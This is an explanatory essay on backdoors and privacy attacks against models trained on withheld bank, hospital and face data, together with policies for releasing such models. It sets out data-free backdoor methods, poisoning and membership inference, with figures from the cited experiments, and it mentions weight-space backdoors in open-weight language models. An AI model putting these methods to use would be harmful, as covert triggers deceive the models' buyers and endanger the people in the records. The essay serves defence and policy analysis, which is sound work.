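# Backdoors and privacy in models trained on financial, patient and identity data

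## Backdoors, withheld training data and who has access to what

A developer can publish the numbers that make up a trained machine-learning model without publishing the records used to train it. Banks, hospitals and face-recognition companies have reason to do this because their records describe people's payments, illnesses and faces. Withholding the records stops strangers from reading them, but it may not stop strangers from tampering with the model or using the published numbers to learn about the people in the records.

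Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, describe a typical case. Bob trains a face-recognition model that performs well and uploads it to a public model market such as Hugging Face, but he does not upload the faces he trained it on. Eve, who may be an insider at the market, takes the model, builds a hidden behaviour into it and puts it back. Alice downloads Eve's version and uses it as her main form of access control. It recognises faces about as well as Bob's original. But Eve knows a signal that makes the model identify anyone as a person she chooses, and she can use it to get in.

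Eve did not need Bob's photographs, because the attack by Lv and colleagues uses unrelated data. Almost all earlier methods needed the original data or something similar, so a developer could reasonably have counted keeping the data secret as some protection against tampering. Researchers call such an attack data-free, meaning that the attacker has none of the model's original training or test data. The name is slightly misleading, because the attacker often uses unrelated "substitute data" instead. Bob may also publish a few test images to show the model off. Lv and colleagues think these would be of little use to Eve, because a model tuned on a handful of examples overfits to them and loses much of what it had learned.

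### A loan model that approves the wrong people

Suppose a bank has a model that reads a loan application as one row of a table, with entries such as income, debts and years at the current address, and answers "approve" or "refuse". During training, a program compares the model's answers on old applications with what happened to those loans, and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the answers improve. The weights determine the model's answer to any application, but nobody can read the lending rule from them as they could from a policy document.

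Now suppose that the model also approves every application with a certain odd value in one field. This hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the odd value is its trigger. Applications without the trigger get the same decisions they would have got without the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoored model as one that performs two tasks, a main task on ordinary inputs and the attacker's task on inputs with the trigger, where both tasks use the same set of possible outputs. Because the outputs are shared, the loan model still answers only "approve" or "refuse", and the form of its answers looks normal.

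Two measurements describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger added that produce the attacker's chosen output. An attacker wants a high success rate and unchanged clean accuracy. When Lv and colleagues put a backdoor into a face-recognition model, clean accuracy fell from 79.08% to 77.22% and the attack success rate reached 100%. A buyer who tested only the altered copy would measure an accuracy of about 77%, and could easily attribute a two-point gap to a different set of test photographs.

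The attack success rate needs to be compared with how often a clean model gives the attacker's chosen answer on triggered inputs, especially when there are only two possible answers, as in loan decisions. The clean face model assigned the attacker's chosen identity to 0.01% of the triggered photographs. But a clean model that sorts people in census data into two income groups already gave the chosen answer for 59.78% of the triggered rows. The backdoor raised that to 98.19%, a gain of about 38 percentage points.

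An attacker can insert a backdoor by poisoning, which means altering some of the data the model will learn from. For example, in a loan model, the attacker writes an unusual value into a small share of past applications and labels them all as good loans. Because that value perfectly predicts repayment in the training data, training adjusts the model's weights to use it. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, did this to a real loan dataset of 589,000 records. By setting a single field to a value outside its normal range, they achieved an attack success rate close to 100%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

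The share of altered records can be very small. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.3% of the pictures in a standard image collection with a simple patch. The resulting model had an accuracy of 94.7% on clean images, the same as an unpoisoned model, and an attack success rate of 100%.

Tajalli and colleagues list three ways to plant a backdoor. An attacker can poison the training data, interfere with the training procedure, or change the weights of a finished model directly. A common way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data for a narrower task. Fine-tuning is an ordinary, legitimate practice. Our bank might buy a general credit model and fine-tune it on its own customers' data, but Eve can use the same procedure to add a backdoor.

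### Integrity and confidentiality

The worry so far has been about integrity: someone has changed what the model does. The other worry is about confidentiality, that someone can learn from the model whom it was trained on. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, keep the two apart as "integrity violation" and "privacy compromise". They note that researchers on machine learning tend to say "privacy" where the rest of computer security says "confidentiality". (Their third category, attacks that make a system slow or useless, has little to do with withheld data.)

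The best-known attack on confidentiality is membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model to work out whether a given person's record was in its training data. That alone can be damaging. For example, if a model was trained only on records of patients at an HIV clinic, an attacker who learns that a man's record was in the data also learns his diagnosis. Other attacks try to recover the content of the records.

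Backdoors and privacy leaks can occur independently. Bob's original model may have no backdoor and still reveal faces from its training data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that even if developers use cryptography to keep the data secret throughout training, others may be able to extract information about it from the finished model. Alice can replace a tampered model with a clean copy once she knows about the tampering, but nobody can recall weights that leak private data once thousands of people have downloaded them. A leak would harm the people in the records, who may not know that the model exists.

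An attacker can compromise a model's integrity in order to invade privacy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov started with a model that counts faces in photographs, which a building manager might use to measure how full a room is. They added a backdoor that made the model identify four specific people whenever a photograph contained the trigger. It identified the right person 62% of the time, compared with 4% without the backdoor, and still counted faces with 87% accuracy. The attack identifies people in new photographs, so it isn't quite a leak of training data, but it shows that a model that looks harmless can be used for covert surveillance.

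### Who holds what

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can read and change them, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Definitions of white-box access vary. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker who also knows the training data and would call Eve's position "grey-box", while Lv and colleagues call it white-box. The wider definition, which requires only the weights, is more useful when the training data is secret.

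| Party | Training data | Weights | Control of training | What this access permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Only the records it supplies | No | No | Poisoning |
| Trainer | All of it | Yes | Yes | A backdoor by any route |
| Code supplier | No | No | Indirectly, through the program | A backdoor written into the training program |
| Base-model provider | Its own, but not the buyer's | Yes, before the buyer's fine-tuning | First stage only | A backdoor meant to survive fine-tuning; changes that make the tuned model leak |
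| Intermediary | No | Yes | Can train the finished model further | A backdoor put into the weights; membership inference |
| Buyer | No, or a few test samples | Yes, if it downloads the model | Its own fine-tuning only | Membership inference |
| Outside user | No | No | No | Queries only: presenting a trigger; membership inference from outputs |

Withholding the training data doesn't stop whoever trains the model from adding a backdoor. A hospital that lacks the computers to train its own model has to give its records to a contractor. In one of the standard scenarios in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the victim supplies clean data and a model design, and the contractor returns a model with a backdoor in it. In another, the attacker posts a poisoned dataset on a public site for others to train on.

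Keeping training data private gives limited protection against that second scenario. It stops people from reading the data, but not necessarily from adding to it, which is how poisoning works. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that poisoning is not feasible when an organisation generates its data internally and can trust it. A bank's ledger may come close to meeting that condition, but loan applications don't, because the applicants fill them in. A hospital network that pools its members' records depends on every member being trustworthy.

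Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added the code supplier to the list of possible attackers. Much of the software in a training system comes from open-source projects and outside vendors, and they showed that a few changes to the code that scores the model's answers can plant a backdoor during training. Keeping the data secret does not prevent the attack. They call it "blind" because the attacker knows the model's task and the general kind of data but sees neither the training records nor the finished model.

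Fine-tuning by the buyer may remove a backdoor that a base-model provider has planted. However, Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have designed backdoors that persist when the buyer retrains only the last few layers.

The remaining party is Eve, the intermediary. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes what she has access to in the case of language models. She can read and change all the model's weights, perhaps because she maintains the model's page, has broken into a publisher's account, or sits between a download site and its users. She has a small collection of her own text but not the victim's private training data, and she cannot see what the victim does with the model afterwards.

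Users now commonly get models through intermediaries. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that three groups that repackage other developers' models, mostly to make them run on smaller machines, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face. Comparing copies from different publishers does little to help a buyer detect tampering. Wang and Buyya (2026), in *EvoCache*, looked at the 100 most popular language models in a format for running models on one's own computer, and found that 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. When they compared different publishers' versions of the same model at the same compression setting, the publishers had no identical file in common in 98.1% of cases. Wang and Buyya were studying download speeds, and the differences they traced had innocent causes, such as the sample data a publisher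 used when compressing the weights. But if honest copies nearly always differ, a difference is not evidence of tampering. If the original developer signed its file, a buyer could tell that an intermediary's copy was not the original, but not what the intermediary had changed.

There is good evidence that people alter models and republish them, but much less that they plant backdoors in the weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid ordinary malware at the end of the model file and later tampered with the chat template, the wrapper that software puts around each message to the model. Neither method relied on the learned weights. Attackers are therefore already using the route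 from Eve to Alice, but five cases of malware are weak evidence of how often anyone has used it for a backdoor of the kind Lv and colleagues built.

After planting a backdoor, an attacker still needs somebody to present the trigger. This is easy with a loan model, because the applicant fills in the form. With a face-recognition lock, the attacker has to go to the door. In some cases the attacker doesn't have to do anything more. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a model rate film reviews as positive whenever the reviews mentioned a certain name, so any reviewer who used the name activated the backdoor without knowing it.

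### What the buyer loses

*SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers test defences against backdoors, lists Alice's position as one of its levels of access, in which the defender has the weights but cannot get the training data. Her position is not unusual, since by Longpre and colleagues' count, models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Most of those models have nothing to do with patients or bank customers, and commercial secrecy probably explains more of the fall than privacy does.

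Someone without the training data cannot run several of the checks for backdoors. Some defences search the training records for poisoned ones, and Pleiter and colleagues found a method of this kind the most effective of those they tried on tabular data. They add that it hardly applies when training was outsourced, because an attacker will not hand over the poisoned records. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique that also needs the records, which traces bad behaviour back to the records that caused it after an attack has been discovered.

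Even if Bob sent Alice the faces, searching them would reveal nothing wrong, because Eve did not touch his data. Tajalli and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared ten attacks. One of their measures is calculated from the poisoned training samples, so it cannot be calculated for a data-free attack, which has no such samples. Alice could still use the original data to see how the model ought to behave, or to train a clean one herself.

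Withholding the training data therefore removes one kind of access for attackers, buyers and any auditor the buyers might hire. This may hardly hinder attackers. The effect on buyers depends on how much they can learn from the weights and whatever test data they can gather themselves.

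## Releasing a model without its training records: patient, bank and face data

How much a buyer receives with a model depends largely on the terms under which the developer got the training records. Researchers must accept a licence with nine conditions before they can download restricted patient records from PhysioNet, a medical data archive at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They must keep the data private, may not try to identify anyone or share their access, and may use the records only for lawful scientific research. They also agree to put the code behind their publications in an open repository. None of the conditions mentions a trained model, so the licence leaves open what should happen to the weights of one trained on these records.

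### Why developers share weights and keep records

Rules on medical and banking confidentiality clearly apply to a file of people's illnesses or payments, but it is often unclear whether they apply to a file of model weights. In Europe, that depends on a legal test of whether the model is anonymous. Consent can further limit how the records may be used. Volunteers in All of Us, a large US health study, agreed to broad research use of their data, but the programme restricts the export of individual records, so researchers have to analyse them in its online workbench.

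There are still good reasons to share the model. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out that others cannot reproduce researchers' results if the trained model cannot leave the secure system. UK LLC (2025), a British service that holds data from long-running population studies, accepts that researchers may want to train a model further elsewhere, test it on outside data or use it in a clinic. Companies also have a commercial motive, because a hospital may want to buy a model that runs on its own computers, which requires the weights.

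Downloadable weights can also protect other people's records, because the model can run where those records are stored. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) describes an exercise-planning system whose developers chose an open-weight language model because it could run inside the All of Us workbench. Using a model available only over the internet would have meant sending participants' data out. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) prohibits users from passing restricted records to third parties through online services and strongly recommends language models that run locally.

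Test samples are scarce for the same reason training data is. Developers usually set aside some of their records for testing, so these come from the same patients or customers under the same terms. A developer can publish only what it can clear separately, perhaps a few photographs of consenting staff or invented patients that show what the input looks like. Even invented patients may need protection. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), British guidance better known by its project name, GRAIMATTER, advises treating synthetic data as personal data.

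A few samples are a poor test of a model's accuracy. A model that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20 samples right. With 100 samples, chance alone will often shift the score of a face model like the one Lv and colleagues tested by four points, about twice the drop their backdoor caused.

### MIMIC hospital records

MIMIC is a collection of de-identified hospital records from Boston, with names and other direct identifiers removed. Researchers around the world get it through PhysioNet and use it to train medical models. In April 2024, PhysioNet addressed model weights in its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC*. It accepts that derived models are valuable, but says that people should treat them as containing sensitive information and that anyone sharing one should do so on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source data.

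This helps an honest checker, because anyone who qualifies to download the model also qualifies to download MIMIC. If the developer says which records it used, the checker can compare the model's behaviour with its training data. Alice, the buyer in the face-recognition example, could not do this. The rule keeps out only people who have not signed the agreement, and membership inference is fairly pointless for anyone who has, because they can open the records.

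PhysioNet applies the same guideline to a formula with ten coefficients as to a language model with billions of weights, because it does not ask anyone to measure how much a given model reveals. This avoids arguments and errs on the side of protecting patients, but it also keeps harmless models from clinics whose staff have no research credentials.

It is also a guideline, issued after researchers had been training models on MIMIC for years and some had made theirs public. ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on MIMIC's clinical notes, became available for anyone to download in 2019. PhysioNet can refuse to host a model or end a researcher's access to its data, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

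### Stanford's CLMBR and MOTOR

Stanford University similarly restricts access to CLMBR and MOTOR, two of its health-record models, on a public website. CLMBR predicts the next code in a patient's record from the codes before it, while MOTOR predicts the time until an event such as a diagnosis. According to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), the original CLMBR research used 3.4 million patient records and the MOTOR research used 55 million, though the downloadable versions may have been trained on different sets.

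Anyone can find the two models on Hugging Face and see a list of their files, but to open the files an applicant has to log in, share contact details and accept a health-data licence. They also need a certificate from an online course in research ethics, with a link that lets Stanford verify it. The terms for MOTOR are nearly identical, and applicants for either model promise not to use it for experiments that harm people.

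The licence is named after EHRSHOT, a set of records from a few thousand Stanford patients that the university released for others to test such models on. A checker who completes the paperwork can therefore apply for realistic test data from the same hospital system. This is less than a MIMIC user gets, because the millions of training records stay at Stanford, but far more than a few samples.

A certificate shows that someone has learned the rules of research, but it is little evidence of what they intend to do. Eve could take the course, get the weights and alter them as freely as if they were open, and nothing technical would stop her from posting the result under another name. She would, however, have to give a name and accept a contract first. Unlike the publisher of a fully open model, Stanford would also have a list of people to warn if someone later found a fault in the model.

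### Taking a model out of a secure research environment

Many British data holders have researchers log in to a secure research environment to analyse records, rather than distributing them. The British literature usually calls this a trusted research environment. According to DARE UK, researchers usually see only the data they need, with names replaced by codes, and they have no internet access and cannot copy and paste data out. They can normally take away only summary results, such as graphs and trends, after staff have checked that nobody could use them to learn about an individual. Statisticians call this check disclosure control.

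Staff know how to check a table for information that could identify someone. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a table showing that a single female accountant from Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant. A checker can spot a cell with one person in it. Software can also help. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes tools that run a risk check whenever a researcher produces a table or plot.

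Staff can release an ordinary regression, a statistical formula with perhaps a few dozen coefficients, even more easily and with very little checking. Each coefficient depends on everyone in the data, and adding a person shifts all the coefficients a little, so in practice nobody can work back to one individual. Ritchie and colleagues find several problems with treating a machine-learning model the same way, although it looks at first like a very large regression.

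The most obvious difficulty in checking a model before release is its size. A model may have millions of weights, and the researcher will probably submit them as a binary file that a person cannot read. DARE UK reports that even when the file is readable, people cannot tell whether the model is safe by inspecting it. In *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities*, Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) had found that trusted research environments relied on manual checking anyway, and thought it probably wasn't fit for purpose.

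Some models contain actual training records. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores patients' records because it makes a prediction about a new patient by finding the most similar ones. Support vector machines, which sort cases into groups by drawing a boundary between them, store the training cases that determine where the boundary lies. A researcher who exports such a model also exports patients' data. Ritchie and colleagues say that researchers may not realise this, and that the staff who check exports cannot always tell stored data from ordinary parameters.

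A model released without its training records can still reveal information about unusual people. A large model has so many parameters that training may fit some of them to one patient with a rare combination of features, and an attacker who knows about that patient can test for the effect. An ordinary regression has fewer parameters, and statisticians have standard tests for finding a person with too much influence on the result.

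Nobody has settled what counts as a disclosure. Ritchie and colleagues show an image that researchers reconstructed from a model. It differs from the original, but a person might well recognise a face from an imperfect copy, and a doctor might recognise an unusual tumour. Computer scientists tend to ask how often an attack succeeds. The people who run the environments often apply a stricter standard, under which no one should even be able to think they have identified somebody, because a mistaken identification can also damage public trust.

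A researcher could also deliberately hide raw data in a trained model's file. Hiding it in a table is hardly worth the trouble, but a file with millions of numbers has room for whole images, and staff have no established way to look for them. Ritchie and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone has misused a secure environment like this. They also say that most work on the risks of trained models is theoretical, with little evidence of how much those risks matter in a working research environment. I am most reassured by their observation that a researcher may produce hundreds of regressions in a project but will want to export only one or two trained models, so staff can spend a long time on each.

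### From GRAIMATTER to RELEASE-AI

The GRAIMATTER team published its recommendations in September 2022 in a DARE UK paper, which sorts the safeguards into controls on what the model contains and controls on how people can query it after release. For the contents, the main advice is for staff to attack the model themselves before anyone else can. They should set aside some relevant data at the start, never show it to the researchers, and use it to run a range of checks on the finished model. For deep-learning models, which have enough weights to memorise records, the team recommends extra measures, such as training on aggregated data or using differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can change the model.

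If a model's safety depends on limiting queries, an outside party should test those limits, and a contract should say who is responsible for them. The environments should also charge for the extra work and list trained models in their public registers of data use.

Several members of the team went on to build software for the checks. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free set of tools with two parts. One extends common types of model to assess the training set-up and warn of settings that are likely to expose information about people. The other runs simulated attacks on the model after training.

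Staff can use the data they set aside to simulate a membership attack. Suppose a hospital model was trained on 1,000 patients' records and staff kept back another 1,000. They run all 2,000 through the model, and an attack program tries to tell which records were used in training, for instance by looking for unusually confident predictions. Guessing would be right half the time, so if the program is right 70% of the time, the model's predictions reveal information about who was in its training data. A result near 50% doesn't guarantee privacy, because the program may do badly on most patients but still pick out a few unusual ones, and someone may develop a better attack after the release.

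These checks are about confidentiality, and none of GRAIMATTER's 17 technical recommendations deals with backdoors, but one would still help. The team recommends that the environment store a snapshot of the software that produced the approved model, so that an auditor can reproduce it. Someone with that snapshot and the original data could retrain the model and compare the two, although this would miss a backdoor in the training data or the software, because both models would have it.

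RELEASE-AI, a more recent framework from an overlapping group, appeared in October 2025 as a poster, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025). *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets it out as 28 statements covering a project from design to release. Each statement has a priority and a named role responsible for it, such as researcher or output checker. Projects also fall into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do.

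GRAIMATTER already included most of the individual safeguards, such as attack tests, differential privacy and query limits. RELEASE-AI adds a way to decide who does what and how many of the safeguards a particular project needs. This helps environments with few staff, which could not apply every safeguard to every model.

Some trusted research environments do not release models at all. UK LLC's December 2025 policy lets researchers bring AI models in but forbids them to take any out, whatever the type or purpose, in case the weights contain information about participants. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025) includes secure model hosting in its framework, which could let people use a model without receiving a copy.

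### Foresight

The terms of use for a set of records can halt a project even if the model is never released. This happened to Foresight, a model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained inside NHS England's secure research environment to predict the next event in a patient's medical history from the earlier ones. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but, according to NHS England, had no access to the data or the model.

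The universities announced the work in May 2025. On 4 June, Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that NHS England had paused it. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it about the use of family doctors' data, which the NHS had collected for Covid research. RCGP (2025) said the committee also wanted NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator. The doctors objected to the purpose of the training, so restricting access to the model did not address their concern.

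The project was still on hold in 2026. That August, the researchers published a preprint, which the campaign group medConfidential, a severe critic of the project, quotes in *The Adolescent Health Study*. The researchers had trained several versions of the model, one on the full dataset, and measured how well it predicted outcomes, but they had not yet asked to export those results when NHS England paused their access. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), also by medConfidential, adds that nobody has since submitted the project for approval.

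The regulator's conclusion is harder to establish. According to medConfidential, it found that NHS England was legally responsible for the data and that Health Data Research UK, a research institute involved in the project, was not, which removed the basis of the doctors' complaint. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), the regulator's record of a request for its correspondence with NHS England, shows that the regulator withheld part of the information.

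The group also argues that models like this should never leave the environment. It wants researchers to test them there and take out only what they have learned, in a form that others can read and challenge. Its example is the finding that dexamethasone helps certain Covid patients. This approach works well for discoveries about treatments, but less well for Foresight, which is meant to make predictions about patients from their individual histories. A list of findings can't make those predictions, so doctors would need some way to query the model.

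### Banks and faces

Banks and payment companies seldom release their models. Stripe announced in May 2025 that it had trained a model on tens of billions of transactions, and Visa's researchers described another, TransactionGPT, later that year. Both companies built their models for their own services, and neither offered the weights for download at the time.

Banks have a reason beyond their customers' privacy to withhold their models. A fraudster who had the weights of a fraud detector could test invented payments on his own computer until one passed. If he has to test them on the live system, each failure is recorded and may get his card blocked. Outside researchers therefore mostly study substitutes, such as models trained on the public loan records that Pleiter and colleagues used, and cannot say whether a bank's own model has the same weaknesses.

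Face data was often released before the models trained on it. In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people gathered from the web, and it took the collection down in 2019 amid criticism that the people had not consented. By then others had copied the photographs and trained models on them, and those models stayed in circulation. The withdrawal hindered honest checkers more than attackers, because checkers can no longer get the photographs from Microsoft, while attackers may be willing to use an unauthorised copy.

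Regulators sometimes act against the model as well. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photographs. Such an order is practical only while the company still controls the models.

### Four ways to release a model

These cases fall roughly on a scale, from weights that anyone can download to models that stay where their developers trained them.

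| Option | Attacker | Honest checker |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Can alter and republish the model, and can attack its privacy offline with unlimited attempts. Does not get the training records. | Can inspect the weights and run any scanner. Usually has no training records and few test samples. |
| Gated weights | Can do the same after passing the gate, but has given a name and accepted a contract. Outsiders need a leaked copy. | Has the same access after some paperwork, sometimes with the training records (MIMIC) or related test data (Stanford). |
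| Query access only | Can present a trigger or attempt membership inference from the outputs. Cannot read or change the weights, and the host can limit and log queries. | Can measure accuracy and try suspected triggers. Cannot inspect the weights or easily tell whether the host has changed the model. |
| No release | Gets nothing from outside. An insider can still tamper with the model. | Gets nothing, unless the developer grants access on site. |

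Each step down the table limits what an attacker can do, and usually what a checker can do too. The steps also differ in how easily a developer can reverse them. A host can shut off queries the day someone finds a leak, and a developer who has released nothing can release later, but open weights can't be recalled. This is a strong reason to start near the bottom of the table for a model trained on patient records.

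The disadvantage to people checking for backdoors is partly a matter of choice. A secure research environment already has the weights, the training records and a procedure for admitting approved outsiders. UK LLC lets researchers bring in models from elsewhere, and an environment could similarly admit an auditor with a backdoor scanner. The auditor would have better access than someone who had downloaded open weights, and could take out a short written report, which staff already know how to check.

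## Experiments that planted backdoors without the training data

When a developer releases a model's weights but keeps the training records private, an attacker has a working model and no examples of the data behind it. For years this made backdoors hard to plant. Poisoning relies on the model also learning from ordinary examples, which keep it accurate on its usual task. An attacker who has only triggered examples can train the model to react to the trigger, but usually ruins its performance on everything else. Researchers first got around this by reconstructing examples from the model itself, then by using unrelated data, and most recently by changing the weights without any data.

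### Rebuilding training examples from the model

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) observed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that people share trained models freely but usually withhold the training data for privacy or copyright reasons. Their main target was VGGFace, a public face-recognition model that can identify 2,622 people.

In their first attempt, Liu and colleagues added the trigger to photographs of people VGGFace had not been trained to recognize, taken from the public collection Labeled Faces in the Wild. They then trained the model a little further on these photographs, using a technique meant to add new abilities without erasing old ones. The trigger worked on 99% of the unfamiliar faces but only 36% of the faces of people the model could already name. They explain that the technique protects what the model has learned by making only small changes to the weights, which can't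 outweigh the strong evidence in a familiar face.

They count this as a failure, which it was for a general attack, but it might have been enough for Eve. If she wants to get through Alice's door and her own face was never in the training data, the 99% figure applies to her. An employee already in the system who wants to pass as the director would have had the 36% chance.

Another attempt is relevant to a developer like Bob, who might publish a handful of samples. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a small part of the training data, trained models on larger and larger pieces of it, and tried to extrapolate the weights that training on all the data would produce. The best version had an accuracy of 64% and an attack success rate of 68%, both too low to fool a buyer for long.

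The experiments succeeded by generating substitutes for the missing data. For each person the model can name, a program starts with an average of many public face photographs and gradually adjusts the pixels until the model gives that person's name with high confidence. The resulting images serve as a substitute training set. The attacker then retrains part of the model on two versions of each image. One is unchanged and labeled with its proper name, and the other has the trigger added and is labeled with the name of the person the attacker wants to impersonate.

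Most of the stand-ins look nothing like the people they replace, because a picture can contain the patterns a model uses to recognise somebody without containing anything a human would recognise. Like attacks on privacy, this attack depends on the weights holding information about what was in Bob's photographs, but it doesn't recover the photographs themselves.

The altered model identified people correctly 75.4% of the time, down from 78.0% before the attack. The trigger worked on 95.5% of the faces of people the model was trained to recognise and on all the faces of everyone else. Liu and colleagues also attacked models for recognising speech, estimating age, classifying the attitude of a sentence and steering a simulated car, and report an average performance drop of 2.35 points on the original data.

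The attack is slower than the paper claims. The paper says it can alter a very complex model within a day, but the reported timings for VGGFace add up to more than three and a half days on a laptop, nearly all of it spent rebuilding faces. The program has to rebuild a face for each person the model can name, so models that recognize more people take longer. The method also works only on models that choose from a fixed list of answers, not on models that write captions, because each reconstruction starts from an answer on the list.

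### Borrowing unrelated data

Lv and colleagues dropped the reconstruction. Their attacker collects data from some other task, or from the web, and fine-tunes the model on it with two aims. When a substitute example has no trigger, the altered model should give the same scores as the original model. When it has the trigger, the altered model should give the attacker's chosen answer. Lv and colleagues combine the two aims in one quantity, which the training program makes as small as it can:

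L = L₀ + λL₁

L₀ measures how far the altered model's scores are from the original model's, summed over the plain substitute examples. L₁ measures how far the altered model is from giving the chosen answer, summed over the triggered examples. The number λ sets the weight of L₁ relative to L₀.

Logits are the raw scores that a model computes for every possible answer before it picks the highest. The altered model learns to copy the original model's logits, so the attacker never needs a correct label. Lv and colleagues could therefore use data about forests, with no income labels, to alter a model that predicts income.

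The trigger half works on unrelated data because the trigger is the only thing the examples containing it share. During training, it appears against many backgrounds that have nothing to do with the chosen answer, so the model learns to link the answer to the trigger and ignore the backgrounds. It makes little difference whether those backgrounds come from a bank's customers or a forest survey.

The other half is more surprising, because it protects a model's performance on relevant inputs by copying its scores for irrelevant ones. A model that sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object may have no category for faces, but given a picture of one it still computes 1,000 scores, perhaps a fairly high one for "wig" and a very low one for "fire engine". It computes them using many of the same weights that detect edges, textures and shapes in photographs of dogs and teapots. If the backdoor training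 damages those weights, the scores for faces change as well, L₀ goes up, and the training program moves the weights back towards values that give the old scores.

Each example also carries much more information than a label with one right answer, because its 1,000 scores show how strongly the original model favoured or disfavoured every possible answer. Matching those scores across thousands of varied pictures limits how differently the altered model can behave on other pictures.

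Weights that matter for dogs and never for faces could still drift without raising L₀. The drift is limited because the attacker starts from the original weights, and nothing in training pushes a weight that affects neither aim. Lv and colleagues don't prove that this is enough, but they compared the original and altered models' scores on a scale where 1 means that the scores have the same pattern. Their altered object-recognition model reached 0.989 on the substitute faces and 0.986 on real photographs of objects. For the income model, whose substitute data was much less like the real data, the figures were 0.965 and 0.938.

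### What happens without the matching

Lv and colleagues tested how much their objective mattered on two models trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They kept the substitute faces but replaced the objective with the one from BadNets, an early poisoning attack. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of pictures for one model and 100% for the other, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing.

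The experiment replaced the whole objective, so it isolates the effect of the matching term less cleanly than deleting only that term would have. It does show that ordinary poisoning with unrelated pictures destroys the model, which anyone would notice after testing it on a few photographs. It also shows that the attack by Lv and colleagues depends on something other than the unrelated pictures.

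Matching alone is not enough either. When Lv and colleagues kept λ fixed throughout training, the face model's accuracy fell by 14 points, to about 65%. They got the much smaller losses by letting the program adjust λ during training to give more weight to whichever aim was behind. This may also explain why they succeeded with Labeled Faces in the Wild, the collection with which Liu and colleagues had failed, since a method that keeps changing the model until the trigger works is less likely to stop at changes too small for the trigger to override a face the model already recognizes.

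They also tried different substitutes for the training data, and comparing these comes closest to measuring what a developer gains by withholding data. With real ImageNet photographs as the attacker's data, one model lost 0.02 percentage points of accuracy and the other 0.05. The losses were 0.82 and 0.65 points with celebrity faces, and 0.34 and 0.36 with composites of four face pictures each. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in every case. Keeping the photographs secret would therefore have lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by less than one point, far too little for a buyer to notice with a few test samples.

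### Faces and census records

Lv and colleagues attacked nine models. These five show the range, and the first two involve data most like the kinds that developers withhold.

| Task of the model | Substitute data | Accuracy before and after | Chosen answer on triggered inputs, before and after | Time to plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming faces (VGGFace) | Other people's faces | 79.08% → 77.22% | 0.01% → 100% | 46 minutes |
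| Predicting income from census rows | Forest-cover records | 80.62% → 80.65% | 59.78% → 98.19% | 55 seconds |
| Recognising objects (ImageNet) | Celebrity faces | 80.56% → 80.22% | 0.11% → 100% | 72 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | Small pictures of animals and objects | 98.08% → 96.10% | 2.28% → 94.46% | 11 minutes |
| Judging film reviews | Sentences from news articles | 83.55% → 81.70% | 50.73% → 100% | 123 minutes |

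The face result is the more alarming of the first two because almost all of the effect comes from the backdoor. The substitute collection held 13,233 photographs, and according to Liu and colleagues, none of them show people VGGFace was built to recognize. An attacker could do the same to a company's face model without any pictures of its staff. The photographs were "unrelated" only in the sense that they showed other people, since they were still photographs of faces.

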